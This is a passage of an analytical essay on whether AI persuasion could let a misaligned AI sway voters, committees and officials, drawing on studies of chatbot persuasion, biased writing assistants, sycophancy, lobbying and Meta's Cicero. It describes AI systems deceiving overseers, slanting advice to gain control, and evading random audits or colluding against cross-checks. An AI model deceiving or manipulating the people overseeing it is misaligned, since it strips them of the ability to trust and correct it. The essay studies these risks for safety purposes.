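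If the campaign gains 7 to 14 votes from its 100,000 texts, it can spend only about $330 to $1,020 on them, or between a third of a cent and one cent each, to match Chen and colleagues' estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. Texting services usually charge more than that. The estimate may still hold for a campaign with a better way of starting conversations.

### Is attention the bottleneck?

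Simon and Tadepalli both think so. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode" persuasion, partly because participants trust the AI by default, whereas a real canvasser has to start talking before the resident closes the door.

The texting figures fit their argument, but they don't test the AI's skill. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told KERA News that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over when somebody answers. The 1.7% reply rate therefore mostly measures how people treat political texts. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* notes that voters ignore these texts and phones filter them. None of the campaigns has published a comparison of how people voted in a group that got the chatbot and a randomly chosen group that didn't, which would show whether the chatbot changed votes.

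Getting a reply is also a kind of persuasion, and an AI might get better at it by writing thousands of opening messages and keeping those that people answer. That would help with voters who read the text without replying, but not with those who delete it unread.

### Covert influence operations

Governments that run secret propaganda have fewer scruples than campaigns, but Tadepalli argues that they have done no better. OpenAI's first report on such operations, from May 2024, covered five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads. A 1 means that its posts stayed within one community on one platform, and a 6 means that it led to a change of policy or a risk of violence. Several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because hardly anyone else was replying.

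Models have improved a great deal since that report, but OpenAI's report of June 2025 described much the same problem. One Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write posts, comments on those posts and internal performance reviews, but attracted little genuine interest. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024.

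These findings are limited because companies can report only the operations they catch. OpenAI can't see what someone does with an open model on their own computer, and the operations it catches may be the clumsy ones. The Breakout Scale also measures spread, so a few well-chosen messages that changed an important person's mind could score very low. Tadepalli mentions that the Midas Project, a campaign group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. He doubts that they changed any minds, but he bases this on his own impression of such posts.

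Still, an operation that changed millions of minds would have to reach millions of people, which is hard to do without leaving traces. The lack of evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that secret AI propaganda has transformed public opinion, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody has used AI to influence a small group.

### The University of Zurich's bots

One experiment tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't signed up for a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used to test its models. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them. The researchers counted the "deltas" that forum members award to comments that change their views, even slightly.

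They tried three versions of the AI. The first was given only the post it was answering. The second was also given another model's guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's earlier posts. The researchers had trained the third on comments that had won deltas. In their unpublished draft, the first version won deltas for 17% of its comments, the personalised one for 18% and the trained one for 9%. The figure for human comments was about 3%.

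The draft claimed that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, which goes well beyond the evidence. The researchers compared their AI comments with whatever other members wrote, including hasty remarks, rather than randomly assigning posts to an AI or an equally diligent human. The accounts also used invented life stories, including those of a rape survivor, a counsellor for trauma victims and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A reader who gave such an account a delta may have been deferring to experience that didn't exist. Because the researchers never published the study, it has not gone through peer review.

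The small gap between 17% and 18% does agree with the larger experiments, where personal information added little.

The reaction was furious when the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Nobody had consented, the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and some members had discussed painful subjects with an AI that falsely claimed to share their pain. The researchers had told the models that the users had agreed to take part. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules. The researchers replied that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that a realistic test required secrecy. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

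Reddit's systems blocked some of the accounts, but the rest carried on for months, until the researchers themselves told the moderators. This supports the worry that covert persuasion can go undetected. It does little to weaken the argument about attention, because people who post on ChangeMyView are asking strangers to argue with them.

### Voters who start the conversation

Ordinary voters increasingly start these conversations too. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). Twice as many had already got election details from an AI search summary, although only 1% called AI their most credible source. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop the Republican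 Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor and asked Claude for help. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate, Nithya Raman.

If one in five of our 100,000 voters did as she did, without a campaign texting them, there would be 20,000 conversations, compared with 170 to 340 from the texts. Most would be much less persuasive than the ones in experiments, since nobody has told the chatbot to win the voter over. But if the chatbot moved one in 100 of these voters towards the same candidate, that would be 200 votes, as many as an irresistible AI might win by text. An effect of that size would be about the same as in Kalla's eight-week test of a covertly persuasive chatbot.

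This could happen only if the chatbot leaned consistently one way, and there is no evidence that it did in 2026. But both parties are trying to influence chatbots' answers. The left-wing group Run for Something has launched a service that tracks what chatbots tell people about candidates and recommends ways to change it. Wilson's organisation has studied which sources the models cite most. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study which found that chatbots described the Republicans' economic message more coherently than the Democrats'. The study suggested that a party can improve how chatbots describe its message by repeating that message across its campaign material, official records and press coverage.

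## Is it easier to sway a few officials than the public?

Political campaigns struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot. The AI in *AI 2027* can reach its audience much more easily, because a committee of ten, the President and some senior officials make the important decisions of 2027. Secrecy keeps the number small. According to a footnote by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the closed group around the project contains 200 OpenBrain researchers, only ten of whom work on alignment, and 50 government officials. According to another footnote, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to intervene.

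Officials may be hard to persuade even if they are easy to reach. Experiments on paid volunteers provide little evidence about how officials would respond, because an official has a staff and a reputation and may have been thinking about the question for months.

### Two votes out of six

Suppose a persuader wants to reverse the October vote, in which six members of the Oversight Committee chose to keep using Agent-4 and four wanted to stop. Winning over one of the six would only produce a tie, so the persuader needs at least two. If each of the six switches with probability p, and none of them affects the others, then:

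chance of reversal = 1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵

Here (1 − p)⁶ is the chance that nobody switches, and 6p(1 − p)⁵ is the chance that exactly one person does. The table shows the results, along with two ways the members might not be independent.

| Chance that each member switches | Members decide independently | All six switch or none does | One convert always brings a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 26% |
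| 10% | 11% | 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 34% | 20% | 74% |

If all six members rely on the same briefing, it might convince all of them or none, in which case the chance of a reversal is p. This helps a weak persuader but hurts one whose chance of convincing each member is above about 8%, because that persuader gets one attempt instead of six.

A convert may also win over a colleague. If that always happened, even a 5% chance of persuading each member would reverse the vote about a quarter of the time. But a lone convert has five colleagues who still disagree with him, and they might persuade him to change back.

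Members of real committees seem to affect each other's votes. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) compares the policies that members of the US central bank's interest-rate committee preferred with the number of dissenting votes. Members often disagreed but rarely dissented. A persuader could therefore change a member's mind without changing her vote, or might win the whole committee by persuading the one person the others follow. The disagreements came more from different beliefs about how the economy works than from different forecasts. Similarly, one more suspicious test result may not do much to persuade a committee member who doubts that an AI could scheme at all.

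In an electorate of a million voters who support Agent-4 by 60% to 40%, a reversal would take just over 100,000 of the 600,000 supporters. If each has a 10% chance of switching, about 60,000 will switch, and a reversal is practically impossible. If each has a 20% chance, about 120,000 will switch, and a reversal is practically certain. With the same chances, the committee would reverse 11% and 34% of the time. A weak persuader should therefore prefer the committee, while a strong one should prefer the public, provided it can get everyone to listen. Agent-5 values reliability highly, but to be 90% sure of reversing the committee, it would need a slightly better than even chance of switching each of the six supporters, which would be hard to achieve.

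Nobody knows the right probability for officials. If committee members were as easy to persuade as the initial opponents in the UK study, 48% of whom switched to the AI's side, the vote would flip 87% of the time. If they were like the Americans in the 2024 election experiment, about 4% of whom switched to the AI's candidate, it would flip 2% of the time.

### Officials who read the research

A few researchers have run experiments on people who hold office. In the first experiment in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), 764 local government officials in Brazil, about half of them mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would improve local children's test scores. Most then learned the result of a real study and estimated again.

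On average, the officials moved 37% of the way towards the study's figure. For example, a mayor who expected a gain of 50 points would move to about 35 if the study had found 10. Roughly a quarter of the officials didn't move at all, though the answer scale was too coarse to register small changes. Officials gave more weight to larger studies and showed no sign of favouring results that confirmed their views.

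The second experiment measured what governments did. At a convention attended by 1,818 mayors, the researchers invited about half, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group used such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. Because most invited mayors didn't attend, the invitation raised that chance by only about 4 points.

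This effect lasted longer than those of most chatbot conversations, probably because a policy can continue after everyone has forgotten the argument for it. That would suit a persuader who needs only a single decision. But this request was easy for the mayors to accept, because the letters were cheap and brought in money, and the advice came from a trusted association of municipalities working with well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues also note that the session may just have reminded mayors about tax collection, although it didn't increase the use of financial incentives for paying tax. A superhuman lobbyist could look for requests as cheap and welcome as this one, but some of Agent-5's goals, such as more control over weapons, would be hard to present that way.

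Officials can also misread good evidence. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested government officials, aid staff and researchers, many of them at workshops run by two development banks. The officials knew less about development programmes than the researchers did, but were more optimistic about them and more certain. Participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad, and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. In this setting, these two biases could lead them to expect effects almost 10% larger than a perfectly rational person with the same starting beliefs would, and to set a range of likely values that was 31% too narrow.

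Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news, so the preference may depend on the setting. If it is real, it would help Agent-5 in November, when Agent-5 shows the committee almost nothing but good news. Nakajima (2021) found that US education officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but didn't prefer experiments to weaker observational research. A persuader could exploit that by supplying studies that look large and relevant. Still, a bias of 10% is more likely to sway someone undecided than an opponent.

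### Lobbyists mostly help their friends

*AI 2027* claims that the political skill of an ordinary corporate lobbyist would be enough for its plot, and political scientists have studied what that skill consists of. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) note that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, avoid their enemies and only occasionally approach the undecided. They find this puzzling because someone whose job was to change minds would do nearly the opposite.

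Their explanation is that lobbyists mainly supply labour. A legislator cares about many causes but has too little time and too few staff to work on them all. Suppose a senator wants better school meals but can spend only a few hours a week on them. A lobbyist can help her achieve more in those hours, without changing her mind, by supplying research, a draft bill and news of which colleagues are wavering. When she is deciding how to vote, though, she also hears from party leaders, colleagues, the White House and her own voters, so the lobbyist's opinion adds little. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, but think the right conditions for it are uncommon.

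If they are right, an AI's biggest advantage as a lobbyist would be the amount of work it could do. A human firm has to ration its hours, while thousands of copies of an AI could draft papers for every ally at once. This would help most before a vote, when allies prepare their case and look for support. Casting the vote takes almost no effort, so extra work wouldn't by itself change how anyone votes. To win over two hostile committee members, an AI would need to be good at persuading opponents, the skill lobbyists seem to use least. The lobbyist claim in *AI 2027* is therefore most convincing for cases like the October vote, where powerful people already favour the outcome the AI is pursuing.

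Even well-funded lobbyists often fail. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues picked 98 issues at random from those that lobbyists were working on in Washington and followed them for four years. On six issues out of ten, policy didn't change at all. An index of each side's spending, staff, campaign contributions and other resources had only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation with success. Organisations on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies did no better than others. Defending the existing policy was one of the best predictors of winning.

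Competition explains much of this. A strong push for change attracts strong opponents, and on 17 of the issues members of *Fortune*'s list opposed each other. Resources may still help despite the weak correlation, because the biggest spenders often face the strongest opposition. Agent-5 has no equally capable opponent, so it could do much better than humans have.

The advantage of the status quo also helps the AIs in some parts of the plot and hurts them in others. Agent-4 is already running in October, so leaving it on preserves the status quo, as does turning down the treaty with China. More autonomy for Agent-5 and a larger military role are changes, so they should be harder to get. But once the committee agrees to one of them, it becomes the new status quo. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that when policy did change, it usually changed substantially, and that presidents were an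 important source of change, so an AI trusted by the President would have the most useful ally in Washington.

### The AI box game

The AI box game, which *AI 2027* mentions in a footnote, is closer to persuading one determined person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced it in 2002 in reply to people who said they would simply refuse to release a dangerous AI.

The two players type to each other for at least two hours. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper grants it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper may resist however he likes, including by dropping out of character, but he has to keep talking. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that the AI has supplied one, and the gatekeeper can't reply that he tested it and it killed the patients. The gatekeeper stood to receive $10 in the first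 game and $20 in the second for keeping the AI in. Yudkowsky wrote most of the rules after those two games.

He played the AI in both games and refuses to explain how he did it. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes playing both roles, reports two wins and proposes rule changes. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives a losing player's account.

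These results are hard to learn much from because the players agree to reveal only who won. A gatekeeper may have met a brilliant argument, or he may have grown tired or decided that losing would make a useful point about AI risk. Commenters on *About the AI Box Experiment* debated whether the gatekeepers could have been Yudkowsky's accomplices. One refused to believe anything about the chats until he saw them, and another pointed out that a chat log could also be fake.

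The players also select themselves. Yudkowsky would play only against people who wanted to keep a superhuman AI in a box and couldn't imagine how it would persuade them to let it out. Their confidence should have made them hard to persuade, but they also took superintelligence seriously enough to spend an evening on the game. A commenter on *The Hardcore AI Box Experiment* thought the game was trivially easy for any gatekeeper who wanted to win. People may also be more eager to write up a surprising win than a loss, so the published games are a poor guide to how often the AI player succeeds. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

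The AI player is only human, and a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for much longer than two hours, so a few genuine losses in the game would be worrying. But the rules also remove most of what protects an official, since the gatekeeper decides alone, can't ask friends and can't check what the AI tells him. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee, including one in which the AI can speak to any member in secret and that member may report the conversation to the others. He said he didn't have time to run them. We would learn far more about *AI 2027* from a committee version, especially if the players published what they said.

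### Repeated attempts and outside checks

Someone who meets the same few people for months gets many chances to persuade them. Suppose each of the six committee members has a 5% chance of switching at each of five meetings and never switches back. The chance of reversing the vote rises from 3% after one meeting to 41% after five. This estimate is optimistic, because a failed attempt may make the next one harder, but the persuader would also learn what each member wants and fears. The members need to agree only on the day of the vote, so an effect that fades within a month may last long enough.

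A capable rival would undo much of this advantage. If each of the six has a 20% chance of switching, the vote reverses 34% of the time. If an equally skilled persuader gives the four members on the other side the same chance of switching, the vote reverses only 18% of the time.

A voting rule can protect a committee even when its members are easy to persuade. If the Oversight Committee had needed eight votes out of ten to keep using a suspect AI, the 6–4 vote would have stopped Agent-4. To stay in use, the AI would have had to persuade two of the four opponents. With a 10% chance of persuading each, it would have succeeded about 5% of the time. Such a rule works only if somebody already suspects the AI, and the President or the company might be able to change it.

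Expertise seems to offer less protection. In the UK study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between researchers and officials. A senior official's expertise may also be in politics or defence, which won't help her judge whether an AI's internal reasoning is honest.

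A senior official would normally leave checking a claim to her staff. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings instead. Good advisers can catch a false claim before it reaches her, but anyone who persuades them is much closer to persuading her. If three advisers check the claim with the same AI, they are all relying on one source.

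## Can an AI gain influence by advising rather than arguing?

An official who asks an AI for help gives it access that few lobbyists get. The AI reads her papers, suggests which options deserve her time and drafts the letter announcing her choice. It can affect the result without arguing with her, because she has asked it to do part of her thinking. If she also stops checking its work, she has become dependent on it, which can happen even if the AI is a mediocre persuader.

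### Why people stop checking

Advice that keeps turning out well gives people a good reason to check less. Suppose a minister's office needs two hours to check a recommendation, and repairing the damage from acting on a bad one would take 100 hours. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the recommendation is bad is above 2% (2 ÷ 100). The office knows nothing about the AI at first, so it has to judge by results. By a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of a failure after n straight successes is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which falls to 2% after 48 good recommendations. The table also shows what happens when mistakes take longer to repair.

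| Cost of acting on bad advice | Good recommendations before checking stops being worthwhile | Time at ten recommendations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 48 | About 5 working days |
| 1,000 hours | 498 | About 50 working days |
| 10,000 hours | 4,998 | About 500 working days |

With these invented numbers, an office could stop checking routine advice within a week without being lazy or naive. It would keep checking the most serious advice for about two years, if it could tell which advice was serious.

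Laplace's rule assumes that the next recommendation will be like the earlier ones. An adviser with its own aims could break that assumption by answering thousands of routine questions well and slanting the one it cares about. If the minister has to cut the transport budget, for example, the AI could leave a cheap option off the list, omit an inconvenient study or describe a fare rise as protecting services. It could do this without writing anything false, and the minister would still make the final decision.

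### Persuasion or deference?

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly imagine AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. In its main example, a politician ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill. His state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI spends hours helping him recover. Later the AI tells him that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. When he asks for evidence against this, it gives him the weakest counterarguments available. The AI has already told him many surprising things that turned out to be true, so he has no particular reason to doubt this claim.

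The post claims that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as distrusting a loyal colleague, but not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

One commenter doubted that this would matter much unless the AI was superintelligent at either persuasion or decision-making, since human technical advisers often have biases, such as exaggerating threats in their field, and democracies have survived them. The author replied that a human adviser can influence only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the important thinking, while an AI could advise many of them and also summarise what they read, and might not need to be especially good at persuasion. The commenter accepted that officials would be tempted to defer to a very capable AI, but said the problem should be called "temptation to defer" rather than persuasion.

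The commenter's term is better, even though advice counts as persuasion under the broad definition that fits the experiments. We can't infer much about how often an official will check an AI's work after a year from how well a chatbot argues with a stranger for 14 minutes. Researchers could separate the effect of an AI's arguments from the effect of its record by having it give people recommendations without reasons. If people followed these about as often as fully argued ones, they would be responding to the record. The author's reply also matters, because the comparison with human advisers is reassuring only while officials can still follow the reasoning behind the advice.

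### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Some experiments have tested AI that influences people while helping them with a task. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it favour social media for half of these people and oppose it for the other half.

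People with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for its side. Some accepted its suggestions to finish quickly, but this doesn't explain the whole effect. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side.

The assistant also affected the opinions people reported. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The average shift in each direction was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be roughly 5 points on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation were 25 points.

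Only 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Participants' posts favoured the assistant's view from the first sentence, so it probably wasn't persuading them gradually with good arguments. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing.

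Three years later, most of the same team published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with Sterling Williams-Ceci as first author. It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing, and the assistant's suggestions moved their views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or roughly 12 points out of 100. That shift is close to the one the AI achieved against the elite debaters, although the topics differ and a five-point scale is a crude measure.

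Another group in this experiment read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their views moved less. The suggestions' effect therefore did not come only from the information they contained. The suggestions also affected the views of the roughly 30% of participants who had an assistant but accepted none of its words.

In the other experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants' views moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's didn't. Warning some people about the bias beforehand, or telling others about it straight afterwards, didn't make the shift smaller. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called this kind of influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on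 social issues*.

Both teams measured opinions soon after the task, so the effect may fade as quickly as that of persuasive conversations. But an official who uses a writing assistant every day would keep seeing new suggestions.

### A biased adviser for the mayor

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to government advice. In it, 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, acted as mayors dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each person proposed a budget, received feedback from GPT-3.5, discussed it with the model and submitted a final version. The researchers had made the model liberal for some participants, conservative for others and neutral for the rest, without telling them.

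| Change in share of budget (percentage points) | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved more than 8% of the budget towards the other party's priorities. This is a large change after an average of about five exchanges with the model, especially since it was giving feedback on a plan the participants had written themselves. In the budget task, 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion, compared with about 6% in a separate task about unfamiliar policies.

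The conservative model emphasised safety and veterans' sacrifices more than the neutral model did, and the liberal model emphasised fairness more. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the models used, but the result was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.07), so a small difference may exist.

Just over half of the people with a biased model recognised that it was biased, but it influenced them about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more than most about AI were influenced slightly less in some comparisons. The experiment was too small for either result to be firm, and its participants were volunteers playing mayors with imaginary money.

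An adviser can evidently change opinions even when nobody intends it to take a side. In the task about unfamiliar policies, the neutral model made both Democrats and Republicans more favourable to the policies that liberals usually support, so the liberal model had no further effect on those policies.

### Advisers that agree too much

Current chatbots tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, even when nobody has deliberately biased them. The Transmitter describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026 that found 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the sycophantic answers more and were more likely to come back for others. They often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

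A sycophantic AI isn't steering anyone towards a goal of its own, so this is weak evidence about an adviser like Agent-5. But people should trust an adviser for the quality of its advice, and these participants also trusted the AI for agreeing with them. An AI could earn trust this way on subjects that don't affect its goals, then use that trust on one that does.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

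In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, used automated tools to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for harmful reliance. They looked for conversations that might leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed the AI a moral judgement or a decision that depended on the user's own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could seriously distort a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. In some conversations about relationships, users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic partner, over 50 to 100 exchanges, and it told them when to send each one. A few users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted and wrote things like "it wasn't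 me".

Even a low rate can affect many people. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users when the paper came out. If each had one conversation a week and one in 2,000 conversations was severe, there would be 400,000 severe cases a week. That rate comes from Claude, though, and may not apply to ChatGPT.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, so companies that train models on these ratings could encourage such conversations. They also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations on which users had sent feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

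Sharma and colleagues object to reliance only when it leaves people with false beliefs or leads them to judge or act against their own values. By that standard, someone who navigates by GPS and forgets how to use the stars isn't harmed, because she can still go where she wants.

For privacy reasons, the researchers could examine only single conversations, so they couldn't see whether a user who checked Claude's answers carefully in January had stopped by June, the change that matters most for advisory dependence. In most cases they also measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

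### Chatbots in government

Officials already have easy access to AI advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* reports that in January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and promised that leading models would soon be on all the department's networks, including classified ones. The post also mentions legislative staff who use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates, and an American general who said that "Chat and I" had become "really close lately". British MPs appear to use chatbots to help write speeches, according to Sharma and colleagues.

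Fisher and colleagues say that language models help with foreign policy in China, law drafting in the United States and parliamentary information in South Africa. But the report they cite dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so it can't describe today's chatbots.

These examples show that officials use AI, but not that they depend on it. A summary or a draft speech could easily be slanted, but there is no evidence in any of these cases that an AI's recommendation changed an official's decision.

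A reader of the LessWrong post brought up a British case that comes closer. A police force banned Israeli fans from a football match. An AI had invented an earlier visit by the team, and the police used it as part of their evidence. Apparently nobody checked the claim properly before the decision. Outsiders later found the error, too late for the fans to attend, and the local police chief resigned.

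### Influence without a plot

The AI in *AI 2027* hides its goals and uses its position as an adviser to pursue them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people. A state needs workers to pay taxes, soldiers to defend it and officials to run it, and all of them can refuse to cooperate. This dependence may give citizens more influence over the state than voting does, though voting is more visible. They compare a state run by AI to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less reason to listen to taxpayers.

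AI would weaken this dependence gradually, through decisions that are each reasonable. A ministry that uses AI works faster than one that doesn't, and a country that slows down to keep people involved may fall behind its rivals. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says. An oversight board might need another AI to understand the work it was reviewing. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that money on influencing the laws and public opinion that might have stopped them.

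Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud helped write both this paper and the study of Claude, which suggests the two are linked. Before people compete with independent AIs, they will probably compete with colleagues who use AI. If those colleagues work faster but let the AI's values replace their own, an increasing amount of important work will reflect values that nobody chose.

The argument's account of incentives is plausible, but the outcome it predicts is much less certain. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the process. He points out that people interpret what is happening to them, organise, strike and elect governments that promise to reverse it. He also mentions reactance, the tendency to resist when something threatens our freedom.

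Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They conclude that this isn't guaranteed, because the pressure in each part of society spreads to the others. Jedlička is right that this underestimates how unpredictable politics can be, but he shows only that people might resist. To stop the process, they would have to succeed in many countries at once while their rivals benefited from giving in.

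### What could limit an AI adviser

An office could solve much of the checking problem by using a second AI adviser and checking only the recommendations on which the two disagree. At ten recommendations a day and two hours per check, checking everything would take 20 hours a day. If the AIs disagreed about one recommendation in 20, checking only those would take an average of one hour a day. This method fails if both AIs have the same slant, which is likely if they come from the same company, or if they cooperate against the office.

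*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the concern that officials whose AIs disagreed might pick a favourite, or lose trust in both and fall behind colleagues who still trusted theirs. The post still recommends enabling competing AIs to expose each other's lies, and preventing a government's copies of an AI from sharing a large memory.

Random audits are simpler. If an office checks one recommendation in 20 at random and always recognises a slanted one, it has about an even chance of catching the AI by the 14th slanted recommendation and a 90% chance by the 45th. An AI that slants its advice on only a few important decisions would probably not be caught. The office would therefore have to check the advice on every major decision, however good the AI's record was.

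Omissions and framing are also hard to spot in a single document. Any one of the mayors' final budgets could have looked reasonable, and the bias appeared only when researchers compared many of them. A government could likewise record what its AI recommends and check the records for a consistent bias.

People also discount advice even when there are no formal safeguards. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer only about 33% of the time. But the AI was biased, and working with it made the participants' own judgements more biased too. Partial resistance may not be enough against an adviser that always leans the same way, since an official who followed contrary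 advice at the same rate would still change a third of the decisions the adviser disagreed with.

Officials may also use AI mainly to justify what they already wanted to do. An official who writes the question and can ask again until she likes the answer has a lot of control over the advice she gets, and a sycophantic model will make this easy. In that case the AI would add confidence and better prose to a decision she had already made. Much of the current use in politics is probably like this, with people asking for speeches and talking points.

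The budget experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The largest changes came from people whose model had a political slant opposed to their own, even though they had already written down what they wanted.

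## Does AI deception persuade people?

An adviser can slant a decision by leaving things out, but Agent-5 in *AI 2027* also lies. Its success depends on whether a model will deceive people when that helps it, whether people will believe the lies, and whether lying persuades them more than telling the truth. Evidence about one of these questions often tells us little about the others, since a model could lie constantly and fool nobody, or fool people with a lie when an honest argument would have persuaded them just as much.

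### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. They negotiate throughout and can break their promises. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy with people and negotiated through typed messages. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than double the human average. According to the forum post *human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*, the other players thought it was a person.

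Cicero combined a planner with a language model. USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* explains that Meta trained both on 125,261 games that people had played online, and that the planner also practised against copies of itself. The planner predicted what everyone would do and chose Cicero's moves, and the language model then wrote messages meant to fit those moves. But Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, as The Decoder describes, and played the latest plan.

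Suppose Cicero, playing England, promises France that England will stay out of the English Channel. A later message from Germany makes an attack on France look better, so Cicero enters the Channel without warning France. The promise matched what Cicero planned when it made it, but France is still worse off for believing it.

Meta's paper said the team had controlled Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful". Courthouse News reports that this sentence stood out to Peter Park of MIT, who led the 2023 survey of AI deception. Park later called Cicero "a master of deception", according to the NY Post's *Meta's AI system 'Cicero' learning how to lie, deceive humans*. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion, thought Cicero was more honest than most human players.

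Much of this dispute is about what counts as deception. Meta compared Cicero's messages with its plans at the time, and Goff compared Cicero with human players, who lie a lot. In Park's survey, a system is deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that help it reach its goal. By that definition, a habit of dropping allies without warning could count as deception even if every promise matched Cicero's plans when it was made.

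Cicero deceived human players, but its victories don't show that it was good at persuading them, because it relied mainly on strategy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that its messages were more transactional than those of top human players, who build alliances.

### Tests without human victims

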